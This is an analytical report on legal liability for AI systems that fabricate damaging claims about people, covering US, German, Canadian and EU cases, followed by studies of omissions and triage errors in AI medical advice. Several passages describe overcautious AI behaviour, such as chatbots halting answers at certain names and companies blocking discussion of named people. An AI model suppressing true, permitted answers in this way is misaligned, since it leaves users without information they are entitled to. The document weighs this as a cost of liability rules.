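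Starbuck also relied on a statement generated by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system that he accused of constantly making things up. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had made much the same point on The Volokh Conspiracy in October 2025, writing that a chatbot's "admissions" are not evidence of the facts. This is surely right, since the model could have invented the figure in the same way as the crimes. Judge Adams nevertheless let the allegation stand. In Delaware, a complaint need only show that success is possible, not probable, and the judge could not rule out that Google's AI tracks its users and had reported the total correctly.

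Google may have better records. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can demand relevant documents through discovery, and Starbuck may learn from them how many people received the claims. The early rulings are therefore important. If plaintiffs had to identify every reader at the outset, most claims about chatbots would fail, because the defendant has the evidence.

States also differ on whether the reader has to believe the claim. Riehl's disbelief counted against Walters in Georgia, but Delaware requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. The Delaware rule gives more protection against rumours that people half believe, though someone who knowingly tests a chatbot for errors is unlikely to think less of anyone because of its output. Volokh would distinguish people who might have been deceived about Starbuck from those who were investigating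 fabrications they already knew about.

### What counts as reasonable care

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that the chatbot would sometimes fabricate information. The court rejected this argument because it would impose strict liability, or liability without fault. A developer would be liable for every mistake, however hard it had worked to prevent mistakes, and could not operate a language model at all. A newspaper also knows that some of its articles will contain errors, and this knowledge alone does not make it negligent.

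Newspaper editors check an accusation of embezzlement more carefully than a restaurant review. A developer could similarly detect sentences that accuse a named person of a crime and check them against a source before showing them to the user. The court did not consider whether a reasonable developer would do this, which is a narrower question than whether it should release the model. Walters offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would follow, so the court had nothing to compare OpenAI's conduct with.

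A better-prepared plaintiff could call an expert to describe such a check and estimate its cost. Even then, as Goldman points out, a standard based on industry practice would favor OpenAI, which is so large that its own practices help set the standard. OpenAI will therefore probably always meet it, while smaller developers may struggle. If no major company checks accusations before release, none of them is negligent under that standard. Under Hand's test, a company could be negligent for skipping a check that was worth its cost, even if every other company skipped it too.

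OpenAI also won on actual malice, which Walters had to prove because he is a public figure. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to "great lengths" to reduce fabrication and called its efforts industry-leading, and Walters did not rebut this. Goldman reads the ruling as implying that working to reduce errors rules out actual malice. If so, the ruling goes too far. A company's general efforts show that it is not indifferent to errors, but it can still know that a specific claim about someone is false.

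Google could learn of false outputs mainly through complaints. Starbuck says that he first contacted the company in December 2023, when its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. He tagged Google and its chief executive in a post on X, and a Google employee emailed him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck then sent letters that reached Google's legal department on or about 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 outputs in the suit came after these letters, starting two days after the second.

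Google's spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard and that the company had addressed them in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The dates of the 22 outputs don't fit that account well. Starbuck's complaint also has a gap, because he did not attach the letters to it, and Adams did not know which false claims they identified. Google would not learn from a letter about an invented assault that its AI would invent a shooting. At most, it would learn that the system was prone to make up crimes about Starbuck. A jury might think Google was reckless to keep answering questions about him without any safeguard, but recklessness is different from knowing that a statement is false.

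Keene's notices fit the legal test better. He says he complained three times between about May and July 2025, and that Google apologised and blamed an AI error. One of the original overviews described him as serving life without parole in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. In an amended complaint of 14 October 2026, Keene alleges that an overview repeated the claim on 15 June 2026, almost a year after he last complained to Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he also objects to newer descriptions of him as a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and says he never sold guns. The court treats him as a public figure for this purpose, so he will have to prove actual malice. Google had not responded to the new complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it in mid-October.

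Even a clear complaint has to reach the right people. A company has no state of mind, so a public figure has to show that the individuals responsible for the publication knew or recklessly ignored the truth. At a newspaper, these are the reporter and the editor. But no employee reads a model's sentence before the user sees it, and the engineers who built the system may never have heard of the person it describes. Google argued that notifying its lawyers did not notify whoever controls the AI. Adams was unwilling to assume the two groups were separate before discovery, since a team manages such a system and the lawyers may be part of it.

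A public figure can therefore hardly ever prove actual malice over the first fabricated claim, because no one at the company could have known about it. The exception is when somebody designed the system to defame them, as Starbuck also alleges, citing another chatbot "admission". For public figures, US law mostly calls for checking after a complaint, when the damage has begun. Only negligence, which protects private people, gives a developer or deployer a legal reason to check beforehand. This may make Wolf River the more important test. The company, a solar contractor, has a good argument that it is a private figure, and if the court agrees, the case could produce the ruling on reasonable care that *Walters* did not.

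Google could also argue that it could not have stopped the outputs. Starbuck's complaint does not explain how the company should have fixed the problem, and Adams held that it did not need to at this stage, but the answer will matter at trial. A developer can't find a false sentence inside a model and delete it, because the model generates each answer afresh. But the company that runs the product can screen answers about a particular person or, more crudely, block all discussion of that person. Keene's case suggests that the company should also repeat the search later to check whether the correction has held.

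### Damage and the money so far

Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no actual damage and was not seeking compensation. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He also could not rely on the rule that presumes damage from serious accusations, because he had admitted there was none and because the false claim related to a matter of public concern, where a plaintiff must prove actual malice to recover presumed damages.

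Wolf River is in a much stronger position because its customers told it why they had cancelled. A letter served with its complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and Quinn Emanuel reports that it is seeking more than $100 million in all. No court has tested these figures. In the latest reported step, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Google had asked too late to move the case to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), so the case went back to Minnesota state court.

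Most victims will not have evidence like this, because an employer who reads a false accusation just doesn't call the applicant back. Starbuck's complaint relies largely on fear. He alleges he has received death threats and worries that somebody will attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. Google argued that Tennessee law applied because he lives there, and that he had not shown how his reputation had suffered. Adams found the alleged distress sufficient even under Tennessee's rule, so did not need to choose between the two states' laws.

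Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his amended complaint, but in a later paragraph he asks for "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. If that means $250 million, it is a hundred times the first figure, and he does not explain the difference in the complaint.

No US court had awarded damages for AI defamation as of October 2025, according to PPC Land, and none of the suits described here has produced an award since. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over similar false claims by its AI. The two sides settled that August, and he went on to advise Meta on bias in AI. The settlement creates no precedent, and it came before any court had decided whether Meta was liable.

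The Delaware and Illinois decisions establish only that two complaints describe something that might be defamation, so they shouldn't count as findings against Google either. Google accepted, for the purposes of its Delaware motion, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on the point. Delaware also requires less of a complaint than federal court does, which made Starbuck's task easier. He must still identify readers and prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

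### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields websites from most suits over what other people post on them. It prevents courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone writes a libellous post on Facebook, the victim can sue the writer but not Meta. Search engines have the same protection for the links and extracts they display.

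Section 230 probably does not cover text that a company's own model writes. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) warned that Google and its competitors might be giving up their protection by adding AI summaries to their results. In a discussion of Starbuck's case for the Hoover Institution, Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer argue that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. A fabricated claim is the clearest example, since no other source provided it. The German court that held Google liable in June 2026 similarly treated AI Overviews as Google's own words, as Stanciuc reported in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (2026).

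No US court appears to have ruled in a defamation case on whether Section 230 applies to AI output. When Google tried to have Starbuck's suit dismissed, its three arguments concerned publication, actual malice and damages, and it did not rely on Section 230.

A summary that accurately repeats a lie from another website would be a harder case, because the website provided the information but the model selected and reworded it. If Section 230 protects such summaries but not fabrications, developers have a strong incentive to keep their models close to the sources. That would reduce fabricated claims, but it would not help people whom the sources defame.

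If a court rejects a company's Section 230 defense, the company may have to wait a long time to appeal. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Meta could not immediately appeal a decision denying it immunity, according to Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. The ruling concerned content from users, but the same rule would presumably apply to AI output. Cope, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that services will have to fight long and costly lawsuits before getting them dismissed. AI companies that rely on this uncertain immunity instead of checking their systems' output would therefore risk higher legal costs.

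### Users who pass a false claim on

Someone who repeats a libel is generally liable as if they had made the statement themselves, provided they were at fault. Attributing the statement to its source, whether a chatbot or a person, is not a defence. The original publisher may also be liable for repetition it could have foreseen, so a victim might sue both the chatbot's developer and the user who repeated the statement.

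The reasoning that helped OpenAI in *Walters* works against careless users. If a reasonable person who has seen ChatGPT's warnings would not believe an accusation without verifying it, then someone who publishes it unverified looks negligent. Riehl checked the claim, found that it was false and did not publish it. If Riehl had published it, Walters would have had a much stronger case against him than he had against OpenAI.

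A public figure suing for defamation must prove more than carelessness. The Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate a claim is not actual malice unless the publisher seriously doubted the claim. A novice who trusts a chatbot completely may therefore be safer from such a suit than an experienced user who knows how often it fabricates. A disclaimer might narrow this difference, but a general warning that AI makes mistakes gives little reason to doubt any particular sentence.

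Users who post the claim online have a further argument, since Section 230 protects users as well as services. The California Supreme Court held in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) that a woman who reposted someone else's article online was immune. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a social media post could argue that the answer came from another "information content provider", the AI company. The company might reply that the user helped to create the answer by asking a leading question. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers discuss the uncertainty over whether the platform or the user is the speaker. No human source made the original statement, so the victim would have nobody to sue if both arguments succeeded.

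### The free-speech objection

Some people want stricter rules for AI companies than the fault-based liability discussed so far, such as automatic liability for every false accusation or a duty to verify accusations in advance. The main objection is that companies would respond by suppressing true statements as well. A voter who asks whether a candidate has a criminal record might get no answer, even when the conviction is real and easy to find. The companies with the most to lose might refuse to discuss named people at all.

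In ordinary defamation cases, US courts take seriously the worry that liability can deter speech. It is the reason for the actual malice rule, and since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) the Supreme Court has not let states hold the press liable for defamation without fault, even when the plaintiff is a private person. In mid-2026 the Court passed up a chance to weaken the actual malice rule when it declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's appeal in his suit against CNN, according to *actual malice*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Dark Helmet on the blog Techdirt. Some federal courts also try to dismiss weak defamation suits early, because the expense of defending them can deter people from speaking. Adams considered this policy in a footnote and decided that it did not change Delaware's ordinary standard for complaints.

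One reply is that a model's output does not deserve the same protection as a person's speech. The developers of the chatbot app Character.AI sought to have claims against them, including one for wrongful death, dismissed on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge in Florida refused in May 2025 (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). That early ruling did not concern defamation. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues more generally that courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause.

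This reply leaves out the people who use the chatbots. They have an interest in receiving true information whether or not a model has any rights, and a voter who asks about a candidate loses information when the model gives no answer. A more convincing reply is that newspapers have been liable for negligence towards private people for half a century and still report crimes. They verify accusations so that they can publish the true ones. Fabricated accusations are of no use to the voter, so free speech is harmed only when a check wrongly blocks a true claim or a company finds a true claim too expensive to check. That harm would be large under automatic liability but smaller under a duty to take reasonable care, because a company that ran a sensible check would not have to pay for the errors that got through.

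A duty to act on complaints seems to restrict speech even less, since it affects only disputed statements. But people also dispute true statements. A convicted fraudster could send Google the same kind of letter that Starbuck sent, and a company that feared a lawsuit might remove whatever anyone complained about. The duty would therefore have to require companies to investigate disputed claims and correct the false ones, rather than delete claims on request. Many complaints about invented crimes would be easy to investigate. Checking Keene's, for example, required only opening the Wikipedia article that Google had cited.

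## Defamation and data-protection claims outside the United States

A court in Munich has faulted Google for not making that kind of comparison. In May 2026 it ordered the company to stop associating two German publishers with scams, without considering whether Google had been careless. Canadian defamation law and European data-protection law also make some claims easier than in the United States.

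### The Munich injunction

One of the publishers runs the online shop Verlagshaus24. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When people typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, meaning "scam".

On 20 January 2026, a search for both terms produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the firm lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money they had already paid and kept changing its name. It ended with a warning to be extremely careful because this was a well-known scam. The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces the whole overview. A second search on 26 January produced a similar answer that also mentioned unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls.

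The system had apparently confused the publishers with another business. Both overviews cited an article in which a law firm warned about a different company. The article never mentioned the publishers. The German book trade association stated in an affidavit that the publishers had no connection with the companies in the overviews.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, including by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced much the same answer. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, and Google argued that this had ended the problem. The judges disagreed, because the system might produce the old claims again and Google had not formally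 promised to pay a penalty if it did.

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued its injunction against Google on 28 May. Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but German courts impose such fines only when the company is at fault. Any fine would go to the state, and the injunction gives the publishers no compensation.

The ruling is also preliminary. In such urgent proceedings, the parties need only make their facts credible, which is easier than proving them at a full trial. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, and told Reuters reporter Foo that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". No ruling on an appeal has been reported.

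### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

German courts have long been lenient with search engines. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, held in 2018 that a search engine must act on a link only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that the web would be unusable without search engines and that no search engine could check every page in advance.

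Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. The Munich judges refused, mainly because the overviews made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The overviews also answered the user's question, arranged the material under new headings and gave advice, which a list of links does not do. Google alone controls the system that writes the overviews, and people don't need them to use the web. Google could also have found the error by comparing its summary with the linked pages, without contacting their owners.

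The judges also worried about leaving victims without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over a statement those websites had never made. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false statement that took investigation to disprove. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* points out that the judges used the EU AI Act's definition of a "provider" to support holding Google responsible, even though they held that the Act gave the publishers no legal claim.

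Some of the accusations may have had a basis in customer reviews, such as the complaint that the firm ignored written enquiries. Google argued that it was only passing these on, but the judges said it had made the claims its own by rewording them. On this reasoning, a company could be liable even when its summary accurately repeats another website's lie. Section 230 leaves liability in that case unclear in the United States.

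The burden of proof also depended on how damaging each claim was. Google had to prove factual claims that could seriously harm the publishers' reputation, and anonymous reviews were not enough. The publishers had to disprove the milder claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, and failed. This resembles a harm tier, because a company in Germany needs evidence for a serious accusation it publishes but can usually leave it to others to disprove a harmless detail.

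### Links and labels

At the hearing, Google said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. German press law holds a publisher responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article corrects the impression it gives, and an AI Overview also makes sense on its own. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to verify every link.

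The heading "Overview with AI" did not help Google either. Further explanation was available behind a three-dot icon, but nothing in the overview itself indicated that it might be unreliable. The judgment therefore does not settle whether a prominent warning on every overview would change the outcome. It probably wouldn't in Munich, because sending readers back to the links would defeat the purpose of the summary.

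### Other German rulings

In Frankfurt, plastic surgeons sued Google under competition law over an AI Overview about penis enlargement. The overview stated that surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outwards, when in fact they cut the ligaments that hold it in place. Because the next lines explained this correctly, the regional court found the answer "ultimately not false" and rejected the application on 10 September 2025 (PPC Land, *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*).

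The judges nevertheless thought that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, and wanted particularly strict standards of accuracy for health information. They left open whether the overview was Google's own statement, according to *Lawsuit against Google AI*, a report by the German technology news site heise online. The case fits awkwardly into harm tiers because patients are most at risk from a wrong description of surgery, but the surgeons sued over lost business. Competition law can enforce accuracy where no individual patient has a claim, but only if a business has a reason to sue.

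In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume maker objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. The court ruled for Google on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. The patent and law firm Grünecker says in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) that the two courts took markedly different views of AI search. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, finds the rulings compatible in *KI Flash* (2026), and its reading seems more convincing. Trademark liability depends on whether Google used the brand to promote its own goods, and Google doesn't sell perfume. Every statement in the Berlin overviews also had a link to a matching search result, unlike the invented connection in Munich.

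Hamburg's regional court had already ruled on a chatbot's claim. On 6 August 2025 the X account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, sent a user a list of German organisations that it said depended on state funding. It claimed that the campaign group Campact got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, directly or indirectly. The operator had a chance to respond but offered no evidence, so the court treated the claim as false and banned it on 23 September, with the same €250,000 ceiling on fines.

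LG Hamburg (2025), a short order, holds the operator responsible for two reasons. The operator had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on its own account, and Grok described its answers as based on facts, which would lead users to give them particular weight. The order concerns a reply that Grok posted publicly and does not consider answers that only one user sees.

These are regional courts, and other judges don't have to follow them. The Federal Court of Justice may first take up the question in a different case. The higher regional court in Hamm decided that case under unfair-competition law on 12 May 2026 and allowed an appeal. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an article on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno describes the rulings from Hamm, Munich, Frankfurt and Hamburg as a convergence. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the Frankfurt judges left open the question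 that the Munich court answered.

### MacIsaac's case in Canada

The Sipekne'katik First Nation, a Mi'kmaw community in Nova Scotia, cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert in December 2025 after reading a false Google summary of his criminal record. The summary listed sexual offences and included a claim that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac said the details came from articles about another man with the same surname. The First Nation later apologised to him.

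His evidence is much stronger than most because he can name a reader who believed the summary and cancelled a concert as a result. Walters had neither a reader who believed the claim nor a loss, and Starbuck has yet to identify some of the readers in his case.

In Canada outside Quebec, a defamation plaintiff has less to prove than in the United States. The plaintiff has to show that the words would damage their reputation, referred to them and reached at least one other person. The court then presumes that the words were false and caused damage. Even a famous plaintiff does not have to prove negligence or actual malice.

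A publisher can defend itself by proving that the statement was true, which Google can hardly do here. In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada created another defence for those who report on a matter of public interest and diligently try to verify the claim. The diligence required rises with the seriousness of the potential harm to the person, so the court had already applied the principle of harm tiers to journalists. If Google relied on this defence, it would have to explain what it did to verify the claim that a named man was a sex offender. An automated check might conceivably count as diligence, but a general effort to reduce errors looks inadequate for so serious an accusation.

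Google could also argue that it only directed readers to other people's work. In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a hyperlink alone does not publish the page it leads to. But that ruling covers hyperlinks, and the First Nation acted on a summary rather than a link.

### Correcting personal data

Defamation law protects reputation among other people, while data-protection law covers false information even if nobody else has seen it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. People can demand a correction under Article 16, and organisations must usually answer within a month. Regulators can fine a company that breaches the accuracy principle up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide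 turnover, whichever is higher. The publishers in Munich could not use these rules because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on his behalf. The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model.

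Holmen would have had trouble suing for defamation because he had asked the question himself and could not show that anyone else had received the answer. Under the GDPR, he doesn't need to show that anyone else read it or that OpenAI intended to accuse him. The GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose of the data, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a writing tool and that it warns users about errors. But someone who asks who a person is wants facts about that person, and a warning doesn't make a false answer accurate.

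By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb objected that the underlying model might still produce the claim when it answered without searching. The dispute is partly about whether the model itself needs correcting or only its output. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to a product's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A reliable output filter could be enough if the Hamburg view is right, but if a particular model does contain personal data, the developer may have to change the model itself.

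Changing the model is difficult because billions of numerical weights jointly determine every answer, and training adjusts the same weights for millions of subjects. A database, by contrast, might have a field for Holmen's criminal record that an employee could clear. Researchers can alter some individual associations in a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues did so by changing the weights in one layer, but they noted that an edit changes a fact in only one direction. A model edited to complete "The Space Needle is in" differently may still name the Space Needle when asked about Seattle's landmarks.

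A fabricated claim is even harder to remove because the model may have generated it from a few details about Holmen and a general pattern of crime reports, so there may be no stored fact to edit. Retraining could make the model decline to answer questions about unknown people, but this would change its behaviour towards everyone.

OpenAI took a similar position in an earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, the company said it could not correct the date and could only block it by filtering everything about the person. A narrower filter is possible in principle, but it would have to recognise the false claim in any wording or language and distinguish the complainant from others with the same name. OpenAI would also have to keep a record of the accusation to block it.

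### Checking before publication or after a complaint

The German cases involve several versions of a duty to check:

- A search engine has to act on a link after notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.
- The operator of a review site has to investigate once a complaint is specific enough to show a violation if its allegations are true, as LG München I (2024) explains. It then has to consider any response from the review's author.
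- A publisher is responsible for its own statements from the moment it publishes them.

The Munich judges put Google in the last group. They wrote that a duty to review an overview might arise only after someone reports it, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had reported theirs. However, they rejected the idea that Google could wait for an obvious violation. Grünecker's lawyers think this part of the judgment may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship, because it affects how these companies must handle every complaint.

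Waiting for complaints lets the company concentrate on a small number of disputed claims. The complainant can also supply evidence that no automated system would find, such as the trade association's affidavit. But the victim has to find the error first, and MacIsaac learned about his only when he lost work. A duty that starts with notice also does nothing about the first publication, however serious the accusation.

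Data-protection law may require some checks before publication. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* on an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The website had removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that an online marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. The ruling concerns advertisements that users submit, so it is uncertain how far it extends to AI answers. But it shows that EU law can require advance checks for one dangerous category of content without requiring a company to check everything.

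It would be sensible to check serious accusations in AI summaries against their sources before release and investigate the rest after a complaint. This check would have caught the invented connection in Munich. MacIsaac's case would have required a closer check, because the convicted man was somebody else but the articles may have described his conviction accurately.

### Would companies stop naming people?

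Lawyers at the law firm Grünecker predict that treating every AI answer as the company's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Google went further in Munich, arguing that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges found that it had neither explained this claim nor made it credible.

There is some evidence that companies suppress names. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write his name. It did the same for Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Such a filter also blocks answers about other people with the same name. But only a handful of names were affected, and Turley lives in the United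 States, which requires proof of fault, so strict liability can't be the whole explanation.

Heise online also reports that Google has cut the share of searches with AI Overviews to below 1% for some sensitive topics, including medicine and finance. It gives no source for the figure, and Google may have made the cut to avoid harming users or its reputation. To test properly whether a ruling like Munich's suppresses true answers, researchers could ask the same answerable questions about real people and firms before and after the ruling, both in Germany and in a country without one, and count how many true answers disappeared.

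In theory, the objection has force because a company earns very little from each answer. If a true answer about a named person earns 5 cents, and one false accusation in a thousand leads to a claim costing €50,000, each false accusation costs the company €50 on average. The company should then answer only when it is more than 99.9% sure, even if users would accept a lower standard.

Checking answers can make them profitable if the check catches enough errors. Suppose a company has 1,000 answers, each 95% likely to be right, and a check that costs 1 cent per answer and passes every true one. The 950 true answers earn 5 cents each, or €47.50, and the checks cost €10. If the check catches 95% of the 50 errors, the remaining 2.5 cost €50 each, or €125, and the company loses €87.50, so it would do better not to answer. If the check catches 99%, the remaining errors cost €25 and the company makes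 €12.50. Under a negligence rule, a company whose 95% check counted as reasonable care would pay nothing for the errors that got through, and would make €37.50.

Strict liability would therefore lead companies to verify claims when their checks are good and to leave the claims out when their checks are mediocre. The Munich ruling creates a weaker incentive than the one in this example, because it orders Google to stop repeating certain claims but awards no damages, which German law generally allows only when the defendant is at fault. Canada's rules come closer to strict liability, and newspapers there still name people accused of crimes. But their reporters can telephone a court, while an answer engine has to decide whether to name someone in a few seconds and for a few cents.

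## Medical claims: how often AI is wrong and what the errors do

A medical answer, unlike a defamatory one, can injure someone through what it leaves out, such as the advice to go to hospital tonight. In the most detailed recent test, omissions made up most of the severe errors, and a system that only checks whether each claim is true would miss them.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient. They took 100 questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care and changed details to hide the patients' identities. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, about 42 on average, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower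 is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

The latest version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. The clinical tools did best. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and omissions made up more than 80% of these errors.

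One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, with other drugs to dampen the reaction. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the dose, referring her urgently to an allergy specialist and involving her oncologist. A fact-checker might object to Gemini's answer, but it would have no reason to object to an answer that described the drug's side effects correctly and left out the oncologist.

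The test may exaggerate omissions. An automated grader compared each answer with the list and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the missing items were counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. This problem is smaller among the severe errors, because an error needed three extreme ratings to count as severe. The cases were puzzling ones that doctors had referred to specialists, and no patient acted on the answers, so the percentages are not rates of injury.

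Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing. It made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Outperforming it is a weak test, since people who get no answer from a chatbot usually try something else. But the result does mean that refusing every medical question would still do some harm.

The study's overall score weights errors by harm tier, counting a moderate error 8 times as much as a mild one and a severe error 24 times as much. VetScore's weights rise about fiftyfold from lowest to highest. Wu and colleagues chose their multipliers because nearby values ranked the models almost identically, so the figures don't measure how much worse a severe injury is for the patient.

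Earlier models also gave unsafe answers to patients' own questions. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), Draelos and colleagues put 222 such questions to four models and judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe.

Doctors don't reliably make up for what AI leaves out. In a randomised part of the NOHARM study, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their scores, but they still did worse than the leading models alone. Physicians who used the assistant averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case and left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's. The scores also depend on how strict the grader is, since a busy doctor may see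 no need to write down the obvious.

### Judging how urgent a problem is

Some of the most dangerous omissions occur in triage, the decision about how soon someone needs care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. It had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

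ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%. Those 64 responses covered only two medical problems. An asthma attack accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. It made no such errors in another 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. It seems to have had trouble when the danger lay in how the illness might develop. In one version of the asthma case, it identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, then played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

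A true but irrelevant detail could also stop an essential suicide helpline banner from appearing. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a 27-year-old man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to his message.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, think much of the 52% comes from the design of the test, which required a letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. They ran the same cases through six other models. On the four emergency vignettes, the models underestimated the urgency 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they answered a more natural message in their own words. But in every free-text error, the models advised same-day care, which the graders had to classify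 as "24 to 48 hours". In a separate experiment with one asthma case, three models chose the emergency letter in at most 24% of attempts, yet recommended emergency care every time in free text.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so they have not refuted the original finding about that product. But their results make 52% a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. They also report that 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on something the patient had to check or report. A good doctor does this too, but the advice then depends on the patient answering accurately.

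Other recent studies are more encouraging about obvious emergencies. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models achieved 89% accuracy and made more mistakes on mild cases than on urgent ones. Half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%, but emergencies are far rarer among real users. If 10 people in 1,000 have one and a chatbot misses half, sending all 1,000 to hospital would catch the other five but cause 990 unnecessary visits. ChatGPT Health overestimated the urgency in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting an appointment, and sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

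*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gives deployers little support for checking only the answers given with low confidence. The chatbots underestimated 23 psychiatric emergencies and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, so deployers could not have used the confidence scores to find the mistakes.

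There is less evidence on what happens to real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports rates of underestimated urgency from 2% to 17%. None of the studies it reviewed reported a serious injury caused by AI triage, but some were small (one had 126 assessments and another had 581) and could easily have missed rare injuries. In another of the reviewed studies, 53% of the patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

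### Why accurate models did not help the public

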